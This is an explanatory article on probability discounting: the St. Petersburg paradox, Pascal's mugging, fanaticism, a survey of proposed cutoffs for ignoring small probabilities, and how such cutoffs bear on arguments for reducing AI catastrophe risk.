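# Cutoffs for ignoring small probabilities, and which estimates of AI catastrophe fall below them

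## What does it mean to ignore a small probability?

Probability discounting is the view in decision theory that people making decisions should treat any probability below some cutoff as zero. It is unrelated to discounting the future. The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed it in 1714 to explain why sensible people refuse to pay much for a gamble with an infinite expected payoff. Philosophers have since revived it in response to arguments in which a minute chance of an enormous gain outweighs everything else. It is relevant to artificial intelligence because part of the case for working on AI's worst risks similarly relies on multiplying a possibly small probability by a very large loss. Whether that probability is small enough to ignore depends on the cutoff and on which probability one compares with it.

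### Expected value

Probability discounting amends a standard rule, which is to choose the option with the greatest expected value. To find an option's expected value, multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the products. Kosonen, in *Expected Value Fanaticism*, compares two charities:

- Charity A saves one person for certain: 1 × 1 = 1 life.
- Charity B has a 1% chance of saving 1,000 people: 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 lives.

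By this rule B is the better choice, although 99 times in 100 it saves nobody.

*Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen 2022) reviews two arguments for following the rule. The long-run argument is that over many gambles, the average gain per gamble almost certainly comes close to the expected value. The other argument rests on a theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which shows that anyone whose preferences meet four conditions chooses as if maximizing the expected value of some measure of how good outcomes are, which economists call utility. One of the conditions is that a person who prefers X to Y and Y to Z also prefers X to Z. The long-run argument is more intuitive, but it gets weaker as probabilities shrink. A donor who supports hundreds of charities like B can count on some successes, but nobody lives long enough for the results to average out when a gamble succeeds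 once in a quadrillion tries.

### The St. Petersburg game

Someone flips a fair coin until it lands heads. If heads first appears on flip n, the player wins 2ⁿ dollars: $2 for heads on the first flip, $4 on the second, $8 on the third. The probability that the game ends on flip n is 1/2ⁿ, so each possible ending adds exactly one dollar to the expected value:

½ × $2 + ¼ × $4 + ⅛ × $8 + … = $1 + $1 + $1 + …

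The game's expected payout is infinite, so a person who maximizes expected money should pay any finite fee to play once. Yet the player wins $4 or less in three out of four games, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* points out, and someone who paid $1,000 per game would lose money in 511 out of 512.

Nicolaus Bernoulli posed the problem in 1713, with a die instead of a coin, in a letter to Pierre Rémond de Montmort. Gabriel Cramer proposed the coin in 1728, with prizes half as large (1, 2, 4, 8 coins), and remarked that nobody of good sense would give even 20 coins to play. His explanation was that people value money for the use they can make of it. If money beyond 2²⁴ coins (about 17 million) brings no further pleasure, the game is worth 13 coins. If pleasure grows only with the square root of the sum, a fair price is just under 3 coins. Nicolaus's cousin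 Daniel Bernoulli published a similar theory in 1738.

That answer works for money, but it does not remove the paradox. In 1934 Karl Menger showed how to restore it by raising the prizes enough to offset the falling value of each extra coin. The prize can also be something that need not lose value as it accumulates, such as days of happy life. Either change brings the paradox back for anyone whose values are unbounded, meaning that there is no limit to how good an outcome can be. The economist Kenneth Arrow concluded that a rational person's values must have a limit, and this remains the main alternative to ignoring small probabilities.

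A more practical objection is that no bank could pay the larger prizes, so anyone who offers the game is lying. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a reply by Alan Hájek and Michael Smithson. If a player thinks there is any chance the offer is genuine, multiplying that chance by the game's infinite expected value still gives an infinite result.

### Pascal's mugging

The problem can also arise without infinite sums. In *Pascal's Mugging*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) imagined a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use magic powers to simulate and kill a number of people too large for anyone to write out in digits. Wilder threats are less probable under the usual method of assigning higher probabilities to simpler hypotheses. But a short formula can name a gigantic number, so the stakes can grow much faster than the length of the threat's description, and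 faster than its probability falls. Yudkowsky's concern was partly practical, because an AI built to calculate in this way might let such a threat override everything else.

The best-known version is Bostrom's (2009) dialogue *Pascal's mugging*. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet and offers to bring back a multiple of its contents the next day. Pascal declines. He sees a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting back 100 livres for the 10 in his wallet, but thinks a return of 20,000 livres is far less likely. The mugger then claims magical powers and offers happy days of life instead of money, which Pascal values without limit. The calculation is as follows.

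- The wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal.
- Pascal puts the probability that the mugger has the powers and will keep his word at one in 10 quadrillion (10⁻¹⁶).
- The mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion (10¹⁸) extra happy days.
- The expected gain is 10⁻¹⁶ × 10¹⁸ = 100 days, less the one day that the wallet is worth.

Pascal finds no flaw in the mathematics, so he hands over his wallet. Someone who accepted an offer like this every second for eighty years would have about a one in four million chance of ever receiving the promised reward.

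One way out is for Pascal's probability to keep falling as the promises grow, as it did when the offer was in livres. The philosopher Peter Baumann argues that it should fall faster than the promised value rises. Robin Hanson makes a related point about offers to help vast numbers of people. In a world with that many people, very few can be in a position to decide the fate of all the rest. Kosonen answers that Hanson's point is weaker when the mugger offers only to lengthen Pascal's own life, since it is less surprising that a person should have great influence over their own future. Baumann's reply is also demanding, because Pascal's probabilities must shrink quickly enough to defeat every offer anyone could make.

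### Fanaticism

The mugging is an instance of a general principle that philosophers call fanaticism. Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* defines it roughly as the claim that for any probability above zero, however tiny, and any finite value v, there is some finite value V large enough that having that probability of V is better than getting v for certain. Fanaticism follows from maximizing expected value when value has no upper bound. In an example from Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation*, one charity will certainly save a thousand lives, while another funds research that will almost certainly achieve nothing but has a 10⁻¹⁸ chance of producing 10²⁷ happy lives. The expected value of the research is a billion lives, a million times that of the first charity.

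The principle is harder to reject than it looks, though most people recoil from such cases. In an example Kosonen discusses, you have one year left to live, and the devil offers you ten happy years with probability 0.999 and immediate death otherwise. You accept. He then offers a hundred years at probability 0.999², then a thousand at 0.999³, and so on. Each trade multiplies the prize by ten and cuts its probability by 0.1%, so each looks like an improvement. After 50,000 trades you have less than one chance in 10²¹ of an immensely long life, and you soon die. To avoid this outcome, you must either refuse one of the trades or deny that a series of improvements adds up to an improvement.

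Wilkinson accepts fanaticism and says one reason to distrust intuitions against it is that people are poor judges of small probabilities. Jurors, for instance, were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of one in 100 as with a rate of one in a million. This weakens the intuitive case against fanaticism but doesn't defeat it, because Pascal's mistake, if he made one, does not seem to come from misjudging how small his chances were.

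### Counting small probabilities as null

Nicolas Bernoulli had taken the opposite view two centuries before Menger. In February 1714 he told Montmort that cases of very small probability "must be neglected and counted for nulls", even where they offer a very great gain (*Correspondence of Nicolas Bernoulli concerning the St. Petersburg Game*, translated by Richard Pulskamp, 2013). He applied this to ordinary lotteries too, saying that when there are one or two huge prizes and a great many tickets, a ticket is worth less than its equal share of the prize money.

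Cramer's theory of 1728 did not satisfy Bernoulli. He replied that people refuse to pay 20 coins because they are almost certain to lose, and that they never consider whether a hundred million coins would please them more than ten million. But he saw that his own proposal required saying how small a probability must be before it counts as nothing, and he thought this impossible to fix exactly. He asked why a chance of 1 in 100 should be ignored but not one of 1 in 99.

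He tried to infer the cutoff from behaviour. If a sensible man will not pay 20 coins to play because he is sure he would win less, then he treats a prize of 32 coins or more as impossible. In Cramer's version the chance of winning that much is 1/32, so this man counts a probability of 1/32 as zero, and the game is worth 2 coins to him. Cramer answered that he could at least ask himself how much wealth would satisfy him, but could never decide when a probability becomes zero.

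Bradley Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, defends a modern form of the view, on which we should discount very small probabilities to zero however much is at stake. The basic procedure has three steps:

1. Set a cutoff.
2. Suppose that nothing with a probability below the cutoff will happen. Strike out those possibilities and scale up the probabilities of the rest, in proportion, so that they again add up to one.
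3. Choose the option with the greatest expected value over what remains.

Take the St. Petersburg game with prizes of 2ⁿ dollars and a cutoff of one in ten thousand.

| Flip on which heads first appears | Probability | Prize | Adds to expected value | At this cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | $2 | $1 | counts |
| 2 | 1/4 | $4 | $1 | counts |
| … | … | … | $1 each | counts |
| 13 | 1/8,192 | $8,192 | $1 | counts |
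| 14 | 1/16,384 | $16,384 | $1 | ignored |
| 15 and beyond | smaller still | larger still | $1 each | ignored |

Thirteen endings have probabilities above the cutoff of one in ten thousand, and each adds $1 to the game's expected value. Scaling up their probabilities to sum to one adds less than a cent, so the game is worth about $13. Lowering the cutoff to one in a million would raise that only to about $19. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger keeps his promise at one in 10 quadrillion, far below one in ten thousand, so he ignores the promise and keeps his wallet. A bigger promise would not change his decision, because the size of the prize doesn't matter once its probability is under the cutoff.

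This calculation used naive discounting, which ignores each outcome whose own probability is below the cutoff. *How to discount small probabilities* (Pruss, 2022) shows how that can go wrong. A game might pick a whole number at random between −1 and some very large N and pay that many dollars. The game is plainly worth playing, but if N is large enough, the probability of every outcome falls below the cutoff, so naive discounting ignores them all and leaves nothing to evaluate.

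Tail discounting avoids this by ranking the outcomes from worst to best and ignoring only the extreme ends whose total probability is below the cutoff. In Pruss's game, it removes a small part of each end and keeps the middle. In the St. Petersburg game, it also counts the fourteenth flip, since the chance of needing fourteen or more is 1/8,192, and the price rises to about $14.

### Which probability, in the case of AI?

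The St. Petersburg game and the mugging each involve only one small probability, the chance of winning the prize. A decision about AI risk involves at least two. One is the probability of a catastrophe, meaning human extinction, permanent disempowerment or the death of a large part of humanity. The other is the probability that a given act, such as a donation or a choice of career, prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened. Kosonen (2023), in *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future*, considers both when asking whether discounting undermines the case for prioritizing the far future.

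The cutoff can be applied to the probability of the catastrophe itself, which can be called the outcome-based reading, or to the probability that one's own act decides whether it happens, which is the difference-making reading. The two can lead to opposite conclusions. A *Summary* of Kosonen's paper gives a conservative estimate that spending $1 billion on AI safety would lower the probability of extinction by at least one in 100,000. Suppose, for illustration, that the probability of extinction from AI is one in 100 and the cutoff is still one in 10,000. On the outcome-based reading, extinction is well above the cutoff, so the reduction in risk counts in full. On the difference-making reading, if one in 100,000 is the right figure, the spending has no value as protection against extinction, however many lives are at stake. A single donor who contributes a small part of the billion has an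 even smaller chance of making the difference.

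## What cutoffs have been proposed?

Proposed cutoffs run from 1 in 64 down to 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. They vary so widely partly because they served three purposes. Some authors wanted to settle what to believe or predict, such as when a court may treat a fact as proved. Some wanted to find a fair price for a gamble. Others wanted to work out which dangers or hopes a sensible person should ignore when deciding how to act. A cutoff that suits one purpose may be wrong for another. For example, a scientist might publish a result that had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being a fluke, but refuse to board a plane with a 1 in 1,000 chance of crashing.

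The exact cutoff makes surprisingly little difference when it is used to price a gamble. The St. Petersburg game with prizes of 2ⁿ dollars is worth about $13 at a cutoff of 1 in 10,000, about $50 at 1 in 2 quadrillion, and about $166 at 1 in 10⁵⁰, because halving the cutoff includes only one more outcome, which adds $1. But the choice of cutoff can determine whether people act on a danger. A danger with a probability of one in a million counts in full if the cutoff is just below that figure, and is ignored if the cutoff is just above it.

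### Courts and games of chance

The largest cutoff is Nicolaus Bernoulli's, and he proposed it to price the St. Petersburg game. In 1728 he had reasoned that a man who refuses to pay 20 coins must be treating a probability of 1/32 as zero. He revised the sum in a letter to his cousin Daniel in 1732, which Neugebauer, in *Moral Impossibility in the Petersburg Paradox*, quotes at length. The man counts the prizes of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 coins and treats anything larger as impossible. Each prize that counts adds half a coin, so the game is worth 2½ coins. The most probable prize he ignores is 32 coins, at 1/64. (Neugebauer's own experimental subjects also seemed to neglect probabilities of 1/64 or less.)

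Nicolaus Bernoulli admitted that this reasoning was "not too exact". But he wanted to find the price that a judge would call fair to both sides, which Daniel's theory did not give. Daniel had worked out what the game was worth to a particular player, given the pleasure that player would get from more money.

The appeal to a judge echoes his uncle, Jacob Bernoulli, whose *Ars Conjectandi* (The Art of Conjecturing) was published posthumously in 1713. Jacob called something morally certain if its probability is so close to complete certainty that nobody can perceive the difference. "Moral" here meant based on opinion or belief rather than strict proof. Descartes's example was that people who have never been to Rome do not doubt that it is a town in Italy, although everyone who told them so could have been lying. Something is morally impossible if its probability equals the gap between moral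 certainty and complete certainty.

Jacob thought it would be useful for magistrates to fix the level of moral certainty, so that judges would have a reference point and could not favour one side. He asked whether 99/100 was enough or whether the law should require 999/1000. These levels correspond to cutoffs of 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000. He gave them as examples of what an authority might choose and did not derive either one.

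He also needed such a level for science, because no finite number of observations makes a conclusion completely certain. In his one worked example, he calculated that it would take about 25,500 draws from an urn to reveal the mixture of balls inside it with a 1 in 1,000 chance of error. Later mathematicians showed that about half as many would do. A less strict standard would also have reduced the number, because a smaller cutoff requires more evidence. Modern statistics uses similar conventions. In 1925 Ronald Fisher suggested 5% as a sufficient level of significance, meaning that a researcher may reject chance as the explanation if chance alone would produce a result at least that extreme less than 5% of the time.

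In 1764, the French mathematician Jean le Rond d'Alembert suggested that nobody would want to risk a fair amount of money on an outcome with a probability of 1/128 or less, however large the prize. He based this figure on his judgement of what people would accept, not on a calculation. The philosopher Samuel Gorovitz proposed the same number for the St. Petersburg game in 1979, also without deriving it.

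### Risks of death that nobody worries about

Georges-Louis Leclerc, Comte de Buffon, a French naturalist who learned of the game from Cramer, based his cutoff on mortality figures rather than gambling. In a 1777 essay, he wrote that a man of 56 had about one chance in 10,180 of dying on any given day, and held that such a chance is nothing to worry about. He concluded that people generally cannot distinguish a probability of 1 in 10,000 or less from zero. This is a cutoff for conduct, and unlike the earlier ones, it applies to a specific period, a single day.

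Buffon argued that because the fear of death is much stronger than any other hope or fear, a probability too small to make a man afraid of dying should be too small to move him in any other way. For money, which matters less, he allowed a larger cutoff of 1 in 1,000. In the St. Petersburg game with Cramer's prizes of 1, 2, 4, 8 coins and so on, this cutoff removes every ending less likely than 1/1,024. The ten remaining endings each add half a coin to the expected value, so the price is 5 coins.

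Buffon supported the figure with what Neugebauer calls the first recorded experiment in statistics. He had a child play the game 2,048 times, and the average prize was 4.9 coins. The close match with his price of 5 was partly luck. Across fourteen later repetitions of the experiment, eleven of them on a computer, the average was 7.3 coins. When two researchers ran the experiment 1,000 times on a computer, the average was 9.8, because a few very long runs of tails, which a cutoff would leave out, brought in enormous prizes.

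Daniel Bernoulli approved of the idea of negligible probabilities in a 1762 letter to Buffon, but asked for a more cautious cutoff of 1 in 100,000. In 1728, he had traced the paradox to the small probability that the game lasts more than 20 or 30 flips. He later developed a different solution, that each extra coin is worth less to a richer player. The two solutions are compatible, and Nicolaus had suggested combining them. Christiaan Huygens, an earlier Dutch mathematician, also used the figure of 1 in 100,000, but in physics, where he regarded that level of certainty as equal to a mathematical proof.

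The Marquis de Condorcet extended Buffon's method and proposed a cutoff of 1 in 144,768. Kosonen explains that this was the difference between the daily risk of death for a man of 47 and that for a man of 37. Condorcet thought a difference this small would not worry anyone. His cutoff is about fourteen times smaller than Buffon's because it is based on an increase in risk that people do not notice, rather than a whole risk that they tolerate.

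It is less clear how far Condorcet supported ignoring small probabilities. Kosonen lists him among the supporters of the idea, while Neugebauer reports that in 1785 he objected to treating small probabilities as zero. He used no cutoff when he priced the St. Petersburg game. In *Mémoire sur le calcul des probabilités*, which he read in Paris in 1784, he argued that the expected value of a gamble is only an average, and that it is a fair price only when the players can repeat the gamble often enough. He considered a game that stops after 14 flips, for which the calculated price is 8 coins. A player who pays this has a 7/8 chance of losing money and a 1 in 16,384 chance of winning 16,376 coins. Condorcet said a reasonable man might well refuse if losing the stake would hurt him and he could not play many more times. The same man might buy a lottery ticket at a worse price because he would not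 miss the money. On this account, his decision depends on the size of the stake and the number of repetitions, so a small probability can still affect it.

### One in a million

The best-known modern figure comes from Gregory Lewis (2022), who suggested in *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* that nobody should worry about falling for Pascal's wager when the probability is one in a million or higher, a level he considered very conservative. Lewis, who works on risks to humanity's survival, was answering people who have this worry because the risk they work on, such as a catastrophe from AI, has a probability of only 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000. He replied that people routinely act on much smaller probabilities and regard this as ordinary prudence.

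He reached it by collecting cases:

- **Aviation.** A jet engine fails about once in 400,000 flight hours, and the chance that a failure leads to a fatal crash is below one in a million flights. Pilots still rehearse engine failures in simulators and plan for one before each take-off, and people admire them for it.
- **Voting.** One estimate puts the chance of casting the deciding vote at between 1 and 10 divided by the number of voters. In an election with more than 10 million voters, the chance is less than one in a million. If such chances counted for nothing, nobody could justify voting in a large election by its effect on the result.
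- **Asteroids.** The rate of collisions large enough to be called planet killers is between one in a million and one in 10 million per century. Astronomers search for such objects anyway, and most people are glad that they do.

Lewis said that probabilities of one in a million or more deserve ordinary treatment, which would make the cutoffs of Buffon (1 in 10,000), Daniel Bernoulli and Condorcet too high. He left open how to treat smaller probabilities, so his figure is an upper limit on cutoffs rather than a cutoff itself. He thought 10⁻¹⁰ "reasonably pascalian" and allowed that different rules might apply at 10⁻⁶⁰. He also noticed that one can make almost any risk look negligible by dividing it finely enough, for instance into single crossings of a road. He suggested that a risk deserves attention if it reaches one in a million on at least one reasonable way of dividing it up.

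One reader replied that whether to ignore a probability should depend on the quality of the evidence for it rather than its size. This reader would take a one-in-a-trillion chance of preventing extinction at face value if it came from a reliable statistical model of asteroids, but not if someone had more or less made it up. Lewis agreed that weak evidence matters but preferred to adjust the estimate itself. Under this approach, someone who finds the case for AI risk outlandish could reduce the probability, perhaps by several orders of magnitude, and should then act on the reduced figure.

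### One in a billion and one in 2 quadrillion

*Thresholds for Pascal's Mugging*, an online survey of modern proposals, reports that the philosopher Christian Tarsney has suggested a cutoff of around one in a billion. It comes from a theory that requires people to prefer one option to another only when the first stochastically dominates the second. Roughly, one option dominates another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value, and a better chance of reaching some level. People compare the total value of the world after each choice, and most of that value depends on things the choice does not affect. Uncertainty about those things can obscure a gamble's effect on the total. If the gamble's chance of success is small enough, it may not dominate a safe alternative even though its expected value is greater.

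The person may then turn the gamble down, but doesn't have to. The probability at which this becomes permissible depends on how wide the background uncertainty is compared with the value of the safe alternative, so one in a billion is a practical estimate rather than a constant of the theory.

Bradley Monton proposes a cutoff of about 1 in 2 quadrillion, which is 200 billion times smaller than Buffon's. The probability that a fair coin lands tails fifty times in a row and then heads is slightly lower, at about 1 in 2.25 quadrillion. Like Buffon, Monton means his cutoff as a guide to which possibilities a sensible person can ignore. According to Kosonen, Monton considers the right level "subjective within reason", so other people may reasonably choose a different one.

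Other proposals give a rule instead of a fixed number. In *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore*, Kaj Sotala argued that some probabilities are so small that they violate an assumption behind expected utility theory. Sotala's rule is to ignore an event if it would happen less than once, on average, over one's lifetime. The cutoff then depends on how often one faces the gamble. Over eighty years, it would be about 1 in 29,000 for a gamble faced once a day and about 1 in 2.5 billion for one faced every second.

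Another rule in the same survey is to ignore probabilities too small to estimate meaningfully. How small that is depends on the subject. Yudkowsky doubted that a person could be 99.99% confident that 53 is prime, but he was willing to put the chance that a random stranger secretly controls a simulated universe below 1 in 10¹⁸. People can make finer distinctions between probabilities for simple claims about familiar subjects than for complicated claims.

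### Events that will not happen

Some writers made the stronger claim that certain very improbable events cannot happen. In 1761 d'Alembert concluded that a coin landing tails a hundred times in a row, which has a probability of about 1 in 10³⁰, is metaphysically possible but physically impossible. In 1843 Antoine Augustin Cournot said the same of a heavy cone balancing on its point. The principle that an event of very small probability will not happen on a given trial became known as Cournot's lemma, and several leading mathematicians saw it as the link between probability theory and the real world. Without it, a theory that gives an event a probability of one in a trillion is compatible with the event happening every day.

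The French mathematician Émile Borel called the principle of ignoring small probabilities "the single law of chance". In 1930, he said that everyone can neglect probabilities below 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. In 1939, according to Neugebauer, he considered an event impossible on the human scale if its probability is below 10⁻⁶, on the terrestrial scale if it is below 10⁻¹⁵, and on the cosmic scale if it is below 10⁻⁵⁰.

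The bounds are smaller for events that have more opportunities to occur. About two billion people were alive in 1939. If each had had a one in a million chance of some accident on a particular day, about 2,000 of them would have had it, so it was practically certain to happen to someone. If each person's chance had been 10⁻¹⁵, the probability of it happening to anyone would have been about 1 in 500,000.

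Borel's bounds therefore concern mainly what to believe and predict. A scientist can use them to decide when to stop expecting an event, or when to give up a theory because something it made absurdly improbable has happened. Whether a person should take precautions against the event may also depend on how bad it would be and how much it would cost to prevent. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti treated belief and decision separately in 1951. He rejected the claim that events of small probability do not occur, but he tolerated neglecting them as a rule for decisions.

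In *How to Disregard Extremely Remote Possibilities* (2015), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel reached the same number as Borel's cosmic bound while thinking about how to act. He is willing to act on some strange possibilities, and gives about a 1% chance to radically sceptical ones, such as that he is now dreaming. But he does not want to let his life be governed by possibilities like a 1 in 10⁵⁰ chance that a god will reward him with 10⁵⁰ lifetimes of pleasure if he raises his arms. He also does not want to set their probability to zero.

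He offers several reasons for disregarding them. For every unlikely god who rewards an action, he can imagine another who punishes it, and the two roughly cancel. He also doubts that 10²⁰ years of bliss are 10²⁰ times as desirable as one year. Finally, he is averse to losses, measured from the life he believes he has, so he might reasonably refuse to give up chocolate for ever in exchange for a tiny chance of an immense reward.

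Schwitzgebel tentatively suggests a cutoff of 1 in 10⁵⁰, roughly the chance of tossing 166 heads in a row. At odds that low, he suggests, no finite reward or punishment could persuade him to accept a substantial loss that is almost certain. Thinking about such possibilities takes time and effort, and if that is itself a large enough loss, he can disregard them without doing the calculation. He would also turn down some gambles with far better odds, including a one in 10 million chance of 10¹⁰⁰ lifetimes of pleasure with death as the other outcome.

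The table lists the proposals from largest to smallest. Only a few come with a period of time.

| Cutoff | Power of ten | Author | Basis | Purpose | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 64 | 1.6 × 10⁻² | Nicolaus Bernoulli | Sensible people will not pay 20 coins for the St. Petersburg game | Pricing | None |
| 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻² or 10⁻³ | Jacob Bernoulli | Examples of levels a magistrate might fix | Belief | None |
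| 1 in 128 | 7.8 × 10⁻³ | D'Alembert | Nobody would risk much money on it | Pricing | None |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻³ | Buffon, for money | Money matters less than the fear of death | Pricing | None |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁴ | Buffon, in general | A 56-year-old man's risk of dying | Conduct | One day |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10⁻⁵ | Daniel Bernoulli | A more cautious version of Buffon's figure | Conduct | None stated |
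| 1 in 144,768 | 6.9 × 10⁻⁶ | Condorcet | Difference between the risks of dying at 47 and at 37 | Conduct | One day |
| 1 in 1 million | 10⁻⁶ | Lewis | Precautions people already take; probabilities at or above this level count | Conduct | Varies: a flight, an election, a century |
| 1 in 1 million | 10⁻⁶ | Borel | Impossible on the human scale | Belief | None stated |
| About 1 in 1 billion | 10⁻⁹ | Tarsney | Uncertainty about the value of the rest of the world | Conduct | None |
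| 1 in 1 quadrillion | 10⁻¹⁵ | Borel | Impossible on the terrestrial scale | Belief | None stated |
| About 1 in 2 quadrillion | 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ | Monton | Personal judgement, within reason | Conduct | None |
| About 1 in 10³⁰ | 10⁻³⁰ | D'Alembert | A hundred tails in a row | Belief | None |
| 1 in 10⁵⁰ | 10⁻⁵⁰ | Borel | Impossible on the cosmic scale | Belief | None stated |
| 1 in 10⁵⁰ | 10⁻⁵⁰ | Schwitzgebel | No finite stake would justify a substantial, almost certain loss | Conduct | None |
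| 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ | 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ | Borel | Negligible everywhere | Belief | None stated |
| No fixed number | Varies | Sotala | Less than one expected occurrence | Conduct | A lifetime |

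## Can any particular cutoff be justified?

Nicolaus Bernoulli could not explain why people should ignore a chance of 1 in 100 but not one of 1 in 99, and every later author who named a number faced the same difficulty. Some defended their number by pointing to risks that sensible people already ignore. Others let each person choose a cutoff, or made the boundary vague. Critics reply that choosing the number is the smaller problem, because any cutoff leads to unreasonable decisions.

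### What sensible people disregard

Buffon and Condorcet took their cutoffs from risks of death that did not worry anyone. The philosopher Martin Smith takes a similar approach in *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk* (2022). He says he would treat the risk of a fatal car accident as de minimis, a risk-management term for risks small enough to ignore, and notes that people commonly ignore small risks in everyday decisions.

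People may ignore a risk either because it is too small to matter or because they can do nothing worthwhile about it. Buffon's man of 56 had about one chance in 10,180 of dying on a given day, and in 1777 he could do little to reduce it. He would surely have pressed a button to remove the day's risk, but someone who counts that risk as zero has no reason to press it. The same daily chance adds up to about 3.5% over a year, which is high enough to justify making a will.

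Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020), in *Against the De Minimis Principle*, distinguish accepting a risk from ignoring it. A patient may weigh a medicine's high risk of side effects and accept it because the expected benefit is greater, whereas someone who ignores a risk leaves it out of the weighing. Buffon's evidence is as consistent with accepting a risk as with ignoring it, so it does not show that the probability should count as zero.

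The difference matters when a precaution is cheap. Lundgren and Stefánsson imagine an analyst ranking paints for a playground by their health risks alone. One paint slightly raises the risk of cancer in children with a very rare condition, and the other does not. If the added risk is below the cutoff, a rule that ignores it completely ranks the paints as equal, although the second is plainly better. Discounters can answer that ignored possibilities may still break ties. But if the safer paint costs one cent more, the paints are no longer tied, and the rule ranks the riskier one higher.

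What people do is therefore better evidence against a cutoff than for one. People may do nothing about a risk because they have no easy way to reduce it, but if they make even a small effort to reduce it, they are giving its probability some weight. This supports Lewis's appeal to pilots who rehearse engine failures, but it does not justify unlimited sacrifices. The forum post *Some thoughts on fanaticism* agrees with the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill that wearing helmets and seatbelts is not fanatical, but denies that this makes it intuitive to make any sacrifice, however large, for a one-in-a-million chance of a very large payoff. Fastening a seatbelt takes almost no effort, and the habit reduces a lifetime's risk, which is far larger than the risk of a single trip.

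Buffon also used the natural death rate to judge what matters. Lundgren and Stefánsson report the philosopher Martin Peterson's objections to a similar proposal, that a man-made risk is negligible if it is no greater than the natural risk of the same kind. Some natural risks, such as radon, a radioactive gas, are not negligible. And how often something happens in nature does not determine how much people ought to care about it.

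Condorcet looked for an increase in risk too small to worry anyone. His method has a related weakness, because how noticeable an increase is depends on the existing risk. Sven Ove Hansson imagines three substances that each add half a percentage point to the risk of death. Peterson uses this example against a test based on scientific detection.

| Risk before exposure | Risk after exposure | What investigators can establish |
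|---|---|---|
| About 0% | 0.5% | Which people the substance killed |
| 1% | 1.5% | That it caused about 5 deaths in every 15, but not which |
| 10% | 10.5% | Nothing, because random variation hides the effect |

The third substance kills as many people as the first. A cutoff based on what people can notice would treat the two differently for no good reason.

### Personal and vague cutoffs

Monton lets each person choose their own cutoff, within reason, and so does not need to derive one. This has a precedent in economics, where people may differ in how much they will give up to avoid a gamble and need not derive their degree of caution from first principles.

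A small difference in caution usually leads to a small difference in behaviour, but a difference in cutoffs can lead to complete disagreement. Suppose some event has a one in a billion chance of killing everyone. A person with a cutoff of one in a million gives this danger no weight, while a person with Monton's cutoff of about 1 in 2 quadrillion gives it full weight and might spend a fortune on preventing it. Neither person is mistaken if both cutoffs are reasonable.

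People could also choose a different cutoff to suit each case. Lundgren and Stefánsson (2023) raise this objection in *Can the Normic de minimis Expected Utility Theory save the de minimis Principle?* against a theory of Smith's that lets people adjust the cutoff. They say that such a principle gives people little help, because in practice it lets them exclude almost anything they already think they should exclude. Someone who follows Monton can avoid this by fixing a number in advance and keeping to it, but being consistent doesn't give anyone else a reason to adopt the same number.

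Peterson proposes a vague cutoff. He asks why anyone should ignore a lifetime risk of 1 in a million but not one that is 0.001% larger, and concludes that there is no sharp line. Similarly, adding a single resident never turns a small city into a big one, yet some cities are clearly small and others clearly big. Some risks may likewise be clearly negligible and others clearly not, with doubtful cases in between. Peterson thinks this explains why people have found it so hard to agree about a cutoff of 1 in a million.

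*In Defense of Timidity*, a paper that supports discounting, turns this idea into a procedure. In its example the cutoff is normally one in a trillion, but it can move between one in a billion and one in a quadrillion depending on the options. Suppose one option has just over a one-in-a-trillion chance of sparing somebody a mosquito bite, and another has just under a one-in-a-trillion chance of producing 10¹⁰⁰ happy lives. A fixed cutoff favours preventing the bite. The paper's rules let the cutoff drop slightly when an option just below it has a far greater expected value, so the second option is counted and chosen. Another rule excludes trivial payoffs such as the bite.

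This moves the problem from one in a trillion to one in a quadrillion, the bottom of the range. The rules let the cutoff fall towards one in a quadrillion whenever a prize is large enough, so that becomes the real cutoff for very large prizes. A chance slightly above it can then outweigh any sure good, while a chance slightly below it counts for nothing. *In Defense of Timidity* accepts a version of this result. It holds that a chance of saving one life, if large enough to count, is better than a chance of saving humanity that falls below the whole range, and regards this as a reasonable disagreement with fanatics. That may be right when the two probabilities are far apart, but it is harder to accept when they are nearly equal.

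The paper also suggests replacing the sudden drop at the cutoff with a smooth curve, so that the weight given to a probability falls gradually to zero. But if value has no upper limit, a large enough prize can make up for any weight above zero, so the point where the weight first reaches zero still acts as a cutoff.

### The devil's offers

Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show why choosing a different cutoff cannot remove the difficulty. They use the devil's offers described earlier, in which each trade multiplies the years of happy life by ten and cuts the probability of getting them by 0.1%. Anyone who avoids fanaticism by refusing one of the trades must hold that at some point no increase in the prize can make up for a slight fall in its probability. Beckstead and Thomas call this position timidity, and probability discounting is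 a form of it.

A discounter accepts each trade until the next one would take the probability below the cutoff.

| Cutoff | Trades accepted | Years of happy life at stake | Chance of getting them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 9,205 | 10⁹²⁰⁵ | Just over 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 13,808 | 10¹³⁸⁰⁸ | Just over 1 in 1 million |
| 1 in 2 quadrillion | 35,214 | 10³⁵²¹⁴ | Just over 1 in 2 quadrillion |

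At a cutoff of 1 in 10,000, the discounter refuses the 9,206th trade although it is just as generous as the 9,205 before it. The cutoff also fails to protect her, since she began with a guaranteed year of life and by then has about a 99.99% chance of dying that night. At Monton's cutoff, her death is almost as certain as if she had accepted all 50,000 trades. *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* recommends discounting partly because people who maximize expected utility needlessly end up, with high probability, "poor and on death's door", so it is awkward that the discounter very probably dies too.

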